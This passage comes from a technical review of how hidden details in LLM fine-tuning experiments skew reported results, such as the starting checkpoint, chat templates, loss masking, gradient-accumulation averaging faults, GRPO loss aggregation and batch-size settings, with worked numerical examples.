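Matrenok and colleagues also show how much a reported gain depends on the checkpoint it is measured from. They took the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint, which had a length-controlled win rate of 18.1 per cent, and tried one more epoch of SFT on the chosen responses before preference learning. On UltraFeedback, whose responses are worse than the model's own, the extra SFT lowered the win rate to 9.8 per cent. Their best DPO model on that dataset reached 39.4 per cent, a gain of 21.3 points over the original checkpoint and 29.6 over the weakened one. On a second dataset, Magpie-Air, whose responses come from a stronger model, the extra SFT raised the win rate to 23.0 per cent, so measuring from that checkpoint would make DPO's gain look smaller.

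A weak baseline makes a method's gain look larger, as a weak starting model does. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, re-examined SRFT, a method that combines SFT and reinforcement learning in one stage. SRFT scored 55.9 on a set of mostly mathematical tests. When they trained an SFT model with the settings from the SRFT paper, it scored 48.3, which is 7.6 points lower. With settings that other papers had already used, SFT scored 53.8, which is 2.1 points lower than SRFT.

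Researchers sometimes use the right weights but measure the starting model's performance incorrectly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu analysed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. In most of them, the score reported for the model before reinforcement learning was well below the official figure, so the improvement from training was unclear.

The starting checkpoint can also change which method performs better. *From SFT to RL*, a 2026 study of models that look for security flaws in code, trained Qwen3-4B with SFT for up to five epochs and ran DPO and ORPO from checkpoints along the way. ORPO beat DPO from the one-epoch checkpoint, but DPO overtook it as SFT went on, so testing only one checkpoint could have produced either ranking. Increasing SFT from one epoch to five raised DPO's score by 34.9 per cent and ORPO's by 14.5 per cent. Feng and Pilanci likewise found that DPO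 often failed to beat SFT alone unless it started from an SFT model, while ORPO depended on this less.

ORPO was designed to replace SFT and preference learning with a single stage. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) points out that ORPO's preference term already rewards a high probability for the chosen response, so ORPO can drop its explicit SFT term and follow a separate SFT stage instead. Running ORPO from the base model and comparing it with SFT followed by DPO tests two complete recipes. If ORPO and DPO both start from the same SFT checkpoint, the experiment compares their losses but uses ORPO in a way its designers did not intend. Either comparison is reasonable if the paper reporting it makes clear which one it is.

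The SFT checkpoint with the highest benchmark score may not be the best starting point for further training. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that SFT on fewer examples, repeated for more epochs, produced higher benchmark scores but smaller improvements in later reinforcement learning. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), the more steps of general SFT Mistral-Small-24B received, the worse it did after reinforcement learning. The study of security flaws found that more SFT helped preference learning, but its SFT data came from the task itself. The sources do not support a general rule about how much SFT is best, so a paper should report the SFT data, the number of epochs and the exact step as well as the starting score.

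### The reference model

DPO's reference model can differ from the checkpoint where training starts. As Matrenok and colleagues note, Meta trained Llama 3 with several rounds of DPO and updated the reference model at each round. Beta was 0.1 throughout, but after the first round it limited the distance from the previous round's model, so the final model could end up much further from the original SFT checkpoint than after a single round.

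The reference model can also change by accident. If a team trains a LoRA adapter with SFT and then continues training the same adapter with DPO, switching the adapter off to get the reference model gives the base model instead of the SFT checkpoint.

A first DPO loss other than 0.693 can reveal such a mistake. Suppose that the starting model already prefers the chosen response more than the reference does, by 5 in summed log-probability. With a beta of 0.1, the first loss for that pair is

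$$-\log\sigma(0.1\times 5)=\log(1+e^{-0.5})\approx 0.474$$

### From a conversation to token numbers

A model receives only a list of numbers. The software produces it in four steps:

1. It stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant.
2. The chat template, a short script that comes with the model, joins the messages into one string. It puts markers around each message and ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Some templates also insert a default system message.
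3. The tokeniser cuts the string into tokens and looks up the number of each one. Most markers are *special tokens*, which have a number of their own.
4. The software may add more special tokens: one at the start of the text, one at the end, and padding for short examples.

Many chat templates write a start token, and many tokenisers add another by default. If text is formatted with such a template and then tokenised with these default settings, it begins with two start tokens, which the model may never have seen in earlier training. Printing the first few token IDs of one example is enough to catch this.

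Matrenok and colleagues found a similar duplication at the other end of the text. TRL's DPO code added an end token even when the template had already written one, and the fault was still there when they published. The extra token counts towards the loss. Its effect largely cancels in DPO if the trained model and the reference model predict it equally well, but not in a loss that averages log-probability over tokens. If the model is almost certain of the extra token, the average for a 40-token response rises from −1.5 to −1.46, while that for a 10-token response rises from −1.5 to −1.36, so the fault would slightly favour short responses.

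Chat templates can differ even within one model family. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), the markers that open the model's turn took 10 tokens for the two smaller models and 14 for the two larger ones, whose template added an empty section for private reasoning. The researchers kept each model's own template because the smaller models' instruction tuning had not included the longer one. Each model used the same template before and after training, so the difference could affect comparisons between sizes but does not affect the gain measured at each size.

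### When training and evaluation use different templates

The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a missing newline or a trailing space can significantly degrade a model deployed after reinforcement learning. To guard against this, Laguna's developers use an automatic check after every generation step in training. It rebuilds the conversation with the template used in deployment and verifies that the result matches the stored text exactly.

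Leaving out the template has different effects in training and in testing. *The Future of Facts* (2026) fine-tuned instruction-tuned models without a template, and they became much worse at following instructions. But *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on 200 mathematics questions with and without the template, keeping the prompts otherwise identical, and all six were less accurate with it. The official template therefore doesn't always give the higher score. A comparison needs the same rule for using the template before and after training, and for every method.

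*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, tested each instruction-tuned model with and without the chat template and reported the higher score for each task. This avoids penalising a model for an unfamiliar format, but it also favours lucky results. With 200 questions and a true accuracy of 50 per cent, a score has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, and the higher of two independent scores is on average 2 points too high. The excess is smaller here because both runs use the same questions. Reporting both scores would avoid the problem.

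A simplified chat template can also hide a fault in training. Several papers gave Llama-3.1-8B a simpler template than they gave Qwen because Llama seemed unable to follow the full system prompt. Limozin and colleagues found that Llama followed the full prompt without difficulty once SFT worked correctly. They suspect that software bugs left the earlier models undertrained.

### Which tokens count in the loss

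Training software can *mask* a token, so the model still reads it but the loss ignores it. Limozin and colleagues describe the standard SFT loss as an average over the response tokens, with the prompt and padding masked. Matrenok and colleagues also call their step SFT, but they used TRL's default at the time, which counted prompt and response tokens alike. With a 300-token prompt and a 100-token response, that default gives each response token a quarter of the weight it would have if the prompt were masked.

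Masking the prompt makes no difference in DPO, because the two responses share the same prompt and its log-probability cancels when the loss subtracts one response's log-probability from the other's. In SimPO it would not cancel, because the loss divides each sum by a different length.

The end-of-sequence token must stay in the loss. Huang and colleagues had to avoid the padding fault that removes it when they reproduced PPO, and Matrenok and colleagues report that TRL's SFT trainer had the same fault. TRL's examples used the end-of-sequence token as the padding token, and the trainer masked every token with that ID. Suppose a response has five tokens and an end token, and is padded to eight positions. Positions 6, 7 and 8 then hold the same ID. The trainer should have masked only positions 7 and 8, but it also masked position 6, so the model was not trained to stop.

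A base model trained in this way may never learn to stop, while an instruction-tuned model may keep some of its earlier ability to do so. TRL's developers have since fixed the fault, but it may still affect older results, which is one reason to report the library version. Using a separate padding token avoids the fault, as does masking by position instead of by token ID.

Models that share a tokeniser can also end their responses with different tokens. Yang and colleagues studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes responses and a teacher model scores each token. Their student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, ends a response with an end-of-text token, while the teacher, the post-trained Qwen3-4B, is more likely to use an end-of-turn token. The training signal for a token is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. If the student gives its end token a probability of 0.8 and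 the teacher gives that token 0.001, the signal is $\log(0.001/0.8)\approx-6.7$, so training makes the student less likely to stop, even if the teacher would also end the response there.

In one experiment where the student and teacher used different end tokens, the probability of the student's token fell from about 0.8 to almost zero, and many responses ran to the length limit. Setting the generation software to accept either token did not help, because the student almost never produced the teacher's token. Treating the two tokens as a single action in the loss largely solved the problem in Qwen3, Llama and Gemma. The configuration files of Gemma 3's base and instruction-tuned models list the same end tokens, but the models tend to stop with different ones. A paper on this kind of student-teacher training should therefore report which token each model actually uses to stop.

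### Per-token numbers across tokenisers

Suppose that two models each give the same response a total log-probability of −60. One tokeniser cuts the response into 40 tokens and the other into 50:

$$\frac{-60}{40}=-1.5\qquad\qquad\frac{-60}{50}=-1.2$$

The second model appears to predict the text better, but both assign the same probability to the whole response. For the same reason, a lower SFT loss per token does not show that one backbone has learned more than another with a different tokeniser. Dividing the total log-probability by the number of characters gives a fairer comparison. If the response has 200 characters, both models average −0.3 per character.

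The choice of tokeniser also affects SimPO's margin. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses have total log-probabilities of −60 and −80 and the same number of tokens. With 40 tokens each, the averages are −1.5 and −2.0, a margin of 0.5. With 50 tokens each, they are −1.2 and −1.6, a margin of 0.4. If the target $\gamma/\beta$ is 0.45, the pair meets it only under the first tokeniser. If the second tokeniser instead needs 50 tokens for the chosen response but only 40 for the rejected one, perhaps because the chosen response contains code, the margin grows to 0.8. SimPO's beta and gamma therefore need a new search when a new backbone has a different tokeniser. The change of tokeniser also affects how much text fits within a length limit.

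### Comparing preference datasets from eight checkpoints

Experiments that compare data need as much care with the starting model as experiments that compare methods. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, trained eight SFT models on each of five open preference datasets and averaged their scores over 14 benchmarks. They kept each model's hyperparameters fixed across datasets. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on the Tülu 3 SFT data with nearly identical settings, because neither had a public SFT checkpoint. For the other six, they used the developers' SFT checkpoints, which were trained on different SFT data.

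The table gives the SFT score of each model and the points it gained from three of the datasets. One of these datasets is called ORPO, which is also the name of a training method, but the training here used a form of DPO.

| Starting checkpoint | SFT score | TuluDPO | UltraFeedback | ORPO dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Tülu SFT | 50.1 | +3.9 | +1.3 | +2.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Tülu SFT | 56.6 | +3.0 | +1.8 | +2.0 |
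| Apertus-8B | 44.9 | +2.8 | +1.6 or +1.8 | +1.8 or +1.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 45.0 | +3.2 | +2.2 or +2.0 | +2.0 or +2.2 |
| SmolLM-3-3B | 46.6 | +4.3 | +2.9 | −0.9 |
| Instella-3B | 43.5 | +2.1 | +1.4 | +0.2 |
| SmolLM-2-1.7B | 34.0 | +1.3 | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 33.3 | +4.3 | +3.3 | +2.4 |

Two rows have alternative values because the paper's summary and its detailed results swap the two datasets.

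TuluDPO gave the largest gain on every checkpoint, but that gain ranged from 1.3 to 4.3 points. If one team had tested TuluDPO on SmolLM-2 and another had tested UltraFeedback on OLMo-2-1B, they would have reported gains of 1.3 and 3.3 points, wrongly putting UltraFeedback ahead. Comparing datasets therefore requires testing them on the same checkpoint. One checkpoint isn't enough to rank UltraFeedback and the ORPO dataset, because their order changes between checkpoints.

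A shared starting checkpoint can still favour one dataset. Lambert and colleagues built the TuluDPO preference data partly from responses by their own SFT models, so it probably suits the Llama model trained on the same SFT data particularly well. That advantage cannot explain why TuluDPO also came first with the six models trained on other SFT data.

TuluDPO is also several times larger than UltraFeedback, with roughly 270,000 pairs, so a full pass through it takes more updates. The experiment therefore shows which dataset works best as released, not which has the best individual pairs. Size doesn't fully explain the results, because UltraMix, the study's own mixture, has 30 per cent fewer pairs than TuluDPO but beat it by 1.1 to 2.5 points from every checkpoint.

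Djuhera and colleagues report using a length-normalised variant of DPO, with a beta of 5 for seven of the models, though they wrongly describe standard DPO as length-normalised. Because this loss averages over tokens, the same beta can have different effects under different tokenisers. Datasets can still be compared within a row, but this is another reason not to compare gains between rows.

### One backbone or several

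Using the same backbone for every method isolates the effect of the method. If the backbones differed, they could explain any difference between the methods. A result from one backbone may still hold only for that backbone, and repeating the whole comparison on others tests how far it extends.

In *TokenRatio*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) repeated their comparison on two named SFT checkpoints, one from Mistral 7B and one from Llama 3 8B. The two versions of their new method, TBPO, had the highest average scores on both backbones. TDPO, an older method, scored 0.9 points below DPO on Mistral and 1.7 above it on Llama. These results support the claim that TBPO outperforms the other methods, and show that the ranking of TDPO and DPO can differ between setups. They cannot show whether the backbone caused that difference, because the preference data also differed.

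Matrenok and colleagues avoided that problem by training two backbones on each of two datasets. With Llama, their method, QRPO, beat the next best method on length-controlled AlpacaEval by 1.4 points on one dataset and 2.8 on the other. With Mistral, it led by 0.4 points on the first and tied with DPO and SimPO on the second. The lead was smaller with Mistral on both datasets, which suggests the lead depends more on the backbone than on the data. For each method, they included or skipped the extra epoch of SFT, depending on which worked better. The results therefore compare methods that shared a backbone but did not always start from the same checkpoint.

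## Effective batch size and how the loss is averaged

Two teams can train different models from the same checkpoint, chat template and data if they group the examples into updates differently. Papers usually describe the grouping with a single number, such as "batch size 128". Readers can't tell from that number what the software counted or how it combined the losses.

### Counting the batch

The effective batch size $B$ is the number of examples that contribute to one update of the weights:

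$$B=b\times a\times d$$

Here $b$ is the micro-batch size, $a$ the number of gradient accumulation steps and $d$ the number of data-parallel GPUs, meaning GPUs that process different examples at the same time. A micro-batch of 4 with 8 accumulation steps on 4 GPUs gives an effective batch size of 128. A team with less free memory can get the same size on the same GPUs with a micro-batch of 2 and 16 steps. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* advises using accumulation only when the larger batch does not fit in memory, because it is no faster than processing a large batch at once.

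GPUs that work together on the same examples count as one in the effective batch size calculation. If each pair of GPUs splits every weight matrix in half and processes the same text, eight GPUs form four data-parallel groups, so multiplying the per-group batch size by eight gives twice the true batch size.

The unit of batch size also differs between methods. In SFT it is normally one sequence, a prompt with its response, but it may be a row if the software packs several short sequences into each row. A batch of 128 rows of 4,096 tokens holds about 524,000 tokens, or roughly 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each.

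In DPO, each example is a preference pair, so a batch of 128 contains 256 sequences. The DPO code in the training library EasyDeL joins the chosen and rejected responses and runs them through the model in one forward pass. A micro-batch of 4 pairs therefore needs about as much activation memory as 8 SFT sequences of the same length.

Papers that use GRPO report batch size as a number of either prompts or sampled responses. *Part I* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of common reinforcement learning techniques, reports a global batch size of 1,024, made up of 128 prompts with 8 responses each. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a global batch size of 128 prompts with 16 responses each, or 2,048 responses, twice as many as in *Part I*. Both papers explain their count, but a table that listed only "1,024" and "128" would make the larger batch look smaller.

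A sampled batch can also be used for several updates. To reproduce GSPO, a variant of GRPO, Hugging Face recommends dividing each sampled batch into four parts and updating the weights after each. A batch of 2,048 responses would then give 512 per update, and after the first update the model would differ slightly from the one that generated the responses. For online methods, a paper therefore has to report the number of prompts, the responses per prompt and the updates per sampled batch.

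### Two averages of the same batch

Suppose a batch has two sequences, one with 10 response tokens and a summed loss of 20, the other with 90 tokens and a summed loss of 90. Averaged over all tokens, the loss is

$$\frac{20+90}{10+90}=1.1$$

If the software processes the sequences as two micro-batches, averages the loss within each and then averages the results, it gets

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{20}{10}+\frac{90}{90}\right)=\frac{2.0+1.0}{2}=1.5$$

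The two calculations also give different gradients, because they weight the tokens differently. In the first, every token has a weight of $1/100$. In the second, each token in the short sequence has a weight of $1/(2\times10)=0.05$, and each token in the long sequence has a weight of $1/(2\times90)\approx0.0056$, so the short sequence gets half of the total weight with only 10 per cent of the tokens.

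For the general case, let a batch have $N$ response tokens, divided into $K$ micro-batches across all accumulation steps and GPUs, and let micro-batch $k$ have $N_k$ of them. The average over all tokens gives each token a weight of $1/N$. The average of averages gives a token in micro-batch $k$ a weight of $1/(K N_k)$. Dividing the second by the first gives

$$\frac{1/(K N_k)}{1/N}=\frac{N/K}{N_k}$$

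So each token's weight is the correct weight multiplied by a ratio: the average number of tokens per micro-batch divided by the number in that token's micro-batch. If all micro-batches have the same number of tokens, the ratio is 1 and the two averages are equal.

Two batches of 128 sequences can give different updates when the loss is averaged within each micro-batch and then across micro-batches. In a batch with 127 sequences of 90 tokens and one of 10, each token in the short sequence has 1.28 times the weight it would have in an average over all tokens if the micro-batch size is 4, 1.79 times if it is 2 and 8.9 times if it is 1. Halving the micro-batch to fit a smaller GPU and doubling the accumulation steps to compensate therefore changes the training objective. The weight also depends on which other sequences share the micro-batch, so the order of the data affects training more than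 it should.

Averaging the loss within each sequence and then across sequences is a defensible alternative to averaging over all tokens. It gives every example equal weight, so long answers do not dominate training, and it does so for any micro-batch size. Averaging over the tokens in each micro-batch and then across micro-batches weights examples equally if each micro-batch holds one sequence, and tokens equally if a single micro-batch holds the whole batch. For sizes in between, the weighting falls between the two, so it depends on how much memory is available.

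### Which losses are affected

SFT is affected because its loss is an average over tokens and responses vary in length. Standard DPO computes one loss per pair and then averages over pairs, so if every micro-batch has the same number of pairs, the average of the micro-batch averages equals the overall average. For example, four pairs with losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 average 0.5, and so do their two micro-batch averages, 0.4 and 0.6. SimPO and length-normalised DPO divide by the number of tokens within each response, before computing the pair's loss, so they are also unaffected. An exception is an incomplete batch, which usually occurs only at the end of an epoch. If ten pairs are split into micro-batches of 4, 4 and 2, each pair in the last micro-batch gets twice the weight of each pair in the others.

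A mixed objective, which adds an SFT term to a preference loss, needs two denominators, the number of tokens for the SFT term and the number of pairs for the preference term. The training service Fireworks AI lets users divide the accumulated gradient by the number of loss tokens, which its documentation recommends for SFT and GRPO, or by the number of sequences, which it recommends for DPO and ORPO. The default is the number of loss tokens. With that default, DPO would give each pair half as much weight in a batch whose responses were twice as long. Users can also turn off the division and do it in their own loss function, as a mixed objective requires.

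Custom loss functions can reintroduce the averaging error in software that has otherwise fixed it. Hugging Face's trainer passes the loss function the number of target tokens in the whole batch. If a custom function does not accept that number, the trainer divides by the number of accumulation steps instead, so any loss averaged over tokens becomes an average of averages again. According to a bug report on GitHub, the trainer skipped both divisions when used with label smoothing, which spreads a little of the target probability over other tokens, and eight accumulation steps made the gradients about nine times larger.

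Even a correct token average can depend on how the software forms batches, because each update has its own denominator. A token in an update with few tokens counts for more than one in an update with many. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026) isolated this effect in language models for speech. Grouping sequences of similar length in the first epoch appeared to help, lowering perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 0.175. When the varying denominator was replaced with a constant and the grouping was left unchanged, the benefit disappeared, and the remaining difference of 0.024 in the other direction was not statistically significant. With shuffled batches, the same replacement changed perplexity by 0.001. Results shifted the same way in all eight paired seeds, so the evidence is good for this setting. It suggests that a claimed benefit of sorting data by length may come from how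 the loss is averaged.

### How the fault came to light

For years, widely used software mistakenly computed the loss as an average of averages. While developing Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues noticed a performance gap between SFT models trained with their own software, Open-Instruct, and models trained in other settings, such as on Google's TPUs. They traced most of the gap to the way Hugging Face's Transformers library averaged the loss. The problem arises when averaging across GPUs as well as across gradient accumulation steps. The final 8-billion-parameter SFT model was trained on 32 GPUs with an effective batch size of 128, or four sequences per GPU, few enough that token counts could differ greatly between GPUs.

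They solved this by summing the losses without dividing, which gives every token the same weight, both within an update and between updates. The gradients become much larger, so settings that depend on their size need to be rechecked. Lambert and colleagues tested several learning rates, loss types and numbers of epochs by training Llama 3.0 on the older Tülu 2 data, and chose a summed loss, a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ and two epochs. Someone who copied the learning rate but used an averaged loss would be using a combination that Lambert and colleagues had not selected.

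The fault became widely known through Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), published on 15 October. It credits one researcher with finding the problem in 2021 and another with rediscovering it that month. Unsloth's developers trained with an effective batch of 16, split in every way from one micro-batch of 16 to sixteen micro-batches of 1. The reported loss rose with the number of accumulation steps. When they removed the denominator, all the curves matched, which showed that the averaging was responsible and not rounding error, a popular explanation. More accumulation steps also moved the trained LoRA weights further from those of the full-batch run, so the fault affected the model as well as the reported loss. By 17 October they had worked with Hugging Face on a fix for its trainers.

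Unsloth also offers a proof that faulty accumulation always gives a higher loss than full-batch training, but the proof assumes that every sequence has the same summed loss, which makes the loss per token higher in short sequences. Without that assumption, the faulty loss can be higher or lower. If the 10-token sequence above had a summed loss of 5 instead of 20, the average of averages would be 0.75, below the token average of 0.95. A normal-looking or even low training loss is therefore no evidence that a run was free of the fault.

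According to Limozin and colleagues, verl corrected its averaging in November 2025, but OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory still had the fault in April 2026. They explain that these libraries inherited the code from pretraining, where the calculation is correct because packing gives every micro-batch the same number of tokens. Matrenok and colleagues report that the fault reappeared despite repeated patches. They also mention a separate fault in Transformers, since fixed, that made the reported gradient norm grow with the number of accumulation steps.

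How much the averaging fault lowers scores probably depends on the data and the micro-batch size. Limozin and colleagues measured its effect for SFT on mathematical reasoning with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using three seeds. Correcting the averaging in OpenRLHF raised the average score from 48.3 to 49.1, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.9, so the gain could be chance. After they fixed an optimiser fault that had lowered the score by about five points, correcting the averaging raised it from 53.4 to 54.0, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.2, which is better evidence of a small effect. Correcting the averaging also made the loss curve less erratic. Many preference-learning methods differ by only about half a point to a point in published comparisons, so a difference of that size is meaningful only if both methods use the same averaging code.

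Matrenok and colleagues state that, for a fixed batch, any division into micro-batches and GPUs should give the same gradient. A researcher can test for this by taking sixteen examples of very different lengths, switching off dropout, and computing the gradient once with a micro-batch of 16 and once with a micro-batch of 1. The two gradients should agree apart from rounding.

### Choices of averaging in GRPO

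Published methods differ in how they average the loss in GRPO. Every token in a response has the same *advantage*, which is positive if the response's reward was above its group's average and negative if it was below. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, and the averaging rule determines how strongly.

The original GRPO averages the loss over the tokens within each response and then over responses. DAPO, a later variant, averages over all tokens in the group. Huang, Zeng and colleagues proposed balanced aggregation, which computes separate token averages for responses with positive advantages and responses with negative advantages. It then combines the two averages, weighting each by its number of responses.

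For example, a group of four responses to a mathematics problem might contain two correct responses of 100 tokens each and two wrong ones of 200 and 400 tokens. With a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the advantages are +1 and −1. The table gives the weight of a single token relative to its weight under token averaging.

| Rule | Correct, 100 tokens | Wrong, 200 tokens | Wrong, 400 tokens | Total weight, correct to wrong |
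|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over all tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 25 to 75 |
| Within each response, then over responses | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50 to 50 |
| Balanced | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50 to 50 |

Averaging within each response favours short answers when the model is right, because it reinforces each of their tokens more strongly. When the model is wrong, it penalises each token of a long answer less than each token of a short one, so wrong answers can grow longer. Averaging over all tokens removes that preference, but if wrong answers tend to be longer, as they often are, the penalties outweigh the rewards. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), which describes a framework for training agents, reports that this could make training unstable later on when many long responses with negative advantages fell into one batch.

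Liu and colleagues compared the first two rules on Qwen3-8B. Averaging over tokens worked better when training started from the base model, while averaging within responses worked better on most datasets when it started from the instruction-tuned model. Huang, Zeng and colleagues also found that the ranking depended on the model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B on two datasets and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks.

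| Model and training data | Peak, over tokens | Peak, within responses | Last step, over tokens | Last step, within responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 36.0 | 35.8 | 33.6 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 35.4 | 34.1 | 32.9 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 48.8 | 49.5 | 43.6 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.4 | 48.1 | 43.5 | 46.1 |

They conclude that token averaging suits Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaging within responses suits Qwen3-1.7B. The last-step scores for Qwen3-1.7B support this on both datasets. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO-17k, which method scores higher depends on whether one compares peak or last-step scores, and the peak scores differ by only 0.2 points. They explain that response lengths varied more in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which makes equal weight per response a disadvantage, while in Qwen3-1.7B the gap in length between right and wrong answers was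 larger. This explanation is more useful than a rule about base and instruction-tuned models, because a team can measure both quantities in its own runs.

Readers cannot tell from the algorithm's name which averaging rule a run used. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives example code for PPO and GRPO, and both versions average within each response first. According to Huang, Zeng and colleagues, verl uses token averaging by default. *ARLArena* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for agents, lists these two rules and two others that sum the token losses in each response before averaging over responses. One of those two also normalises for length.

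When training agents, one attempt at a task can produce several training samples. *Agent Lightning v1.0* notes that the number of samples often depends on incidental causes, such as the text splitting into different tokens when it is tokenized again. If each sample has equal weight, an attempt split into four samples counts four times as much as one kept as a single sample. The framework therefore averages over all tokens of an attempt first, then over attempts.

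Token averaging in GRPO can also have the accumulation fault, since the denominator has to cover the whole batch or group. *ForkGRPO* (2026) describes its averaging briefly and clearly. It divides the loss by the number of newly generated tokens for each prompt, then averages the gradients across workers and sums them over accumulation steps. Readers can tell from this that every prompt has equal weight and that doubling the accumulation steps doubles the size of the gradient.

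### Updates per epoch and the learning rate

An epoch over the 60,000 preference pairs used earlier takes 469 updates at a batch size of 128 and 1,875 at a batch size of 32. Both runs process the same data with practically the same number of operations, but the optimiser takes four times as many steps with the smaller batch. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate or less in each update, so at the same learning rate, the run with the smaller batch can move up to four times as far from the starting model. In DPO, beta is supposed to control that distance, so the difference could be mistaken for an effect of beta.

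The learning-rate schedule also depends on the number of updates. Most runs raise the rate gradually at the start (warm-up) and lower it towards the end. A warm-up of 100 steps takes up 21 per cent of the run at a batch size of 128 but only 5 per cent at 32, whereas a warm-up set to 10 per cent of the run scales with the run's length. A checkpoint saved after the first epoch of a two-epoch run also differs from a finished one-epoch run, because its learning rate is still high when the one-epoch run's has already fallen to its final value.

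The weak SFT baseline that Limozin and colleagues identified in the SRFT paper used twice the batch size and a tenth of the learning rate of their stronger baseline, with a linear schedule. Over the same number of epochs, that means half as many updates and a twentieth of the total step length, before any difference in schedule. Limozin and colleagues changed all three settings together, so we can't tell from their result how much the batch size contributed, though the learning rate probably mattered most.

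When researchers compare preference losses on the same pairs, using the same batch size and number of epochs gives every method the same number of updates. Meng and colleagues did this with SimPO and its competitors. The shared batch size may still suit some methods better than others. Rankings of LoRA variants, for example, can reverse when the batch size changes. If one method needs more memory and has to use a smaller per-device batch, gradient accumulation can keep the effective batch size equal. If the effective batch sizes differ, each method needs its own learning-rate search.

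### Small batches without accumulation

Many practitioners use accumulation because they expect small batches to make training unstable. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, argue that the instability comes mostly from leaving one of Adam's settings unchanged. Adam divides each step by the square root of $v_t$, a running average of the squared gradient:

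$$v_t=\beta_2\,v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient at update $t$, and $\beta_2$ (unrelated to DPO's beta) sets how slowly older gradients lose weight in the average. A gradient's contribution halves after $n$ updates, where $\beta_2^{\,n}=1/2$. At $\beta_2=0.95$, that takes 13.5 updates, which is 216 sequences with a batch of 16 but only 13.5 with a batch of 1. With so few examples, the average becomes noisy, and the step size fluctuates with it.

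Marek and colleagues propose keeping the half-life fixed in tokens. When the batch size changes from $B$ to $B^*$ and the sequence length stays the same, the new setting is

$$\beta_2^*=\beta_2^{\,B^*/B}$$

Going from a batch of 16 to a batch of 1 changes 0.95 to $0.95^{1/16}\approx0.997$, which brings the half-life back to about 216 sequences.

They tested the rule mainly in pretraining. With a 30-million-parameter model, they searched the learning rate and Adam's two decay settings jointly for batch sizes from 1 to 4,096. The smallest batches reached the lowest loss and were least sensitive to poor settings. The best learning rate grew only about threefold between a batch of 1 and a batch of 1,024, whereas the common square-root rule would have raised it 32-fold. They also repeated another researcher's experiment in which batches of 16 and 32 had done worse than 128 and 256. That experiment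 had kept $\beta_2$ at 0.95 throughout. Once they rescaled $\beta_2$, the small batches did as well as the large ones, so the earlier gap came from leaving $\beta_2$ untuned.

The evidence is weaker for larger models. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, Adam with a batch of 1 beat a standard configuration with a batch of 512, but that configuration came from the literature because searching for a better learning rate would have taken too much compute. On a 124-million-parameter model, where each optimiser's learning rate was tuned, the two batch sizes performed equally well. These results are better evidence that small batches can match large ones than that they outperform them.

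Marek and colleagues recommend the smallest batch that keeps the hardware fully used, which on a single device may be a few thousand tokens. They advise against gradient accumulation unless several devices hold separate copies of the model and the connection between them is slow. Accumulation also uses more memory, because the GPU has to keep a full set of gradients between micro-batches. For an 8-billion-parameter model, those gradients take up 16 GB in 16-bit precision. Without accumulation, software can apply each layer's update during the backward pass and then discard that layer's gradient.

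Their fine-tuning experiment trained the base version of Gemma 3 4B on mathematics problems for five epochs, with eight learning rates for each method. As in the example above, they set $\beta_2$ to 0.95 for a batch size of 16 and 0.997 for a batch size of 1. Adam could train with a batch size of 1 and no gradient accumulation. Replacing Adam with Adafactor, an optimiser that stores far less, gave the best trade-off between accuracy and memory, and used close to the same amount of memory as LoRA.

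The experiment covers one model and one dataset, and does not include preference learning. In DPO with a batch of 1, each update would depend on a single preference label, and these labels are often wrong. The noise may average out over many small steps, but the experiment does not test that. Fine-tuning examples also vary in length, unlike the equal-length sequences that can be used in pretraining. With a batch of 1, an SFT loss averaged over tokens gives each example equal weight, just as the accumulation fault does with micro-batches of 1. Moving from a batch of 16 to a batch of 1 therefore shifts weight towards short responses, unless the loss uses a sum or a constant denominator.

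The advice applies to people designing their own runs. Someone reproducing a DPO result with a batch size of 128 on a single GPU should keep gradient accumulation, because a batch size of 1 would turn 469 updates into 60,000 and require a new learning rate and $\beta_2$. Papers rarely state $\beta_2$ for fine-tuning. PyTorch's AdamW defaults to 0.999, which gives a half-life of 693 updates. At a batch size of 128, that is about 89,000 pairs, more than the whole dataset, whereas a $\beta_2$ of 0.95 would give about 1,700 pairs.

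## Maximum sequence length and truncation

The batch size is the number of examples used in each update, but the model may read only part of each example because training software usually truncates, or cuts off, anything beyond a maximum length. The context budget is the maximum number of tokens for the prompt and response together, and the rule for handling longer examples.

A paper that gives only "maximum length 1,024" doesn't specify how overlong examples were handled or whether other limits applied. The software may limit the prompt separately, and it may cut from the start or the end of a sequence. Some libraries drop overlong examples instead of cutting them. Online methods also have a generation limit, the most tokens the model may write in one response during training, and evaluation has its own.

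### What a limit of 1,024 tokens removes

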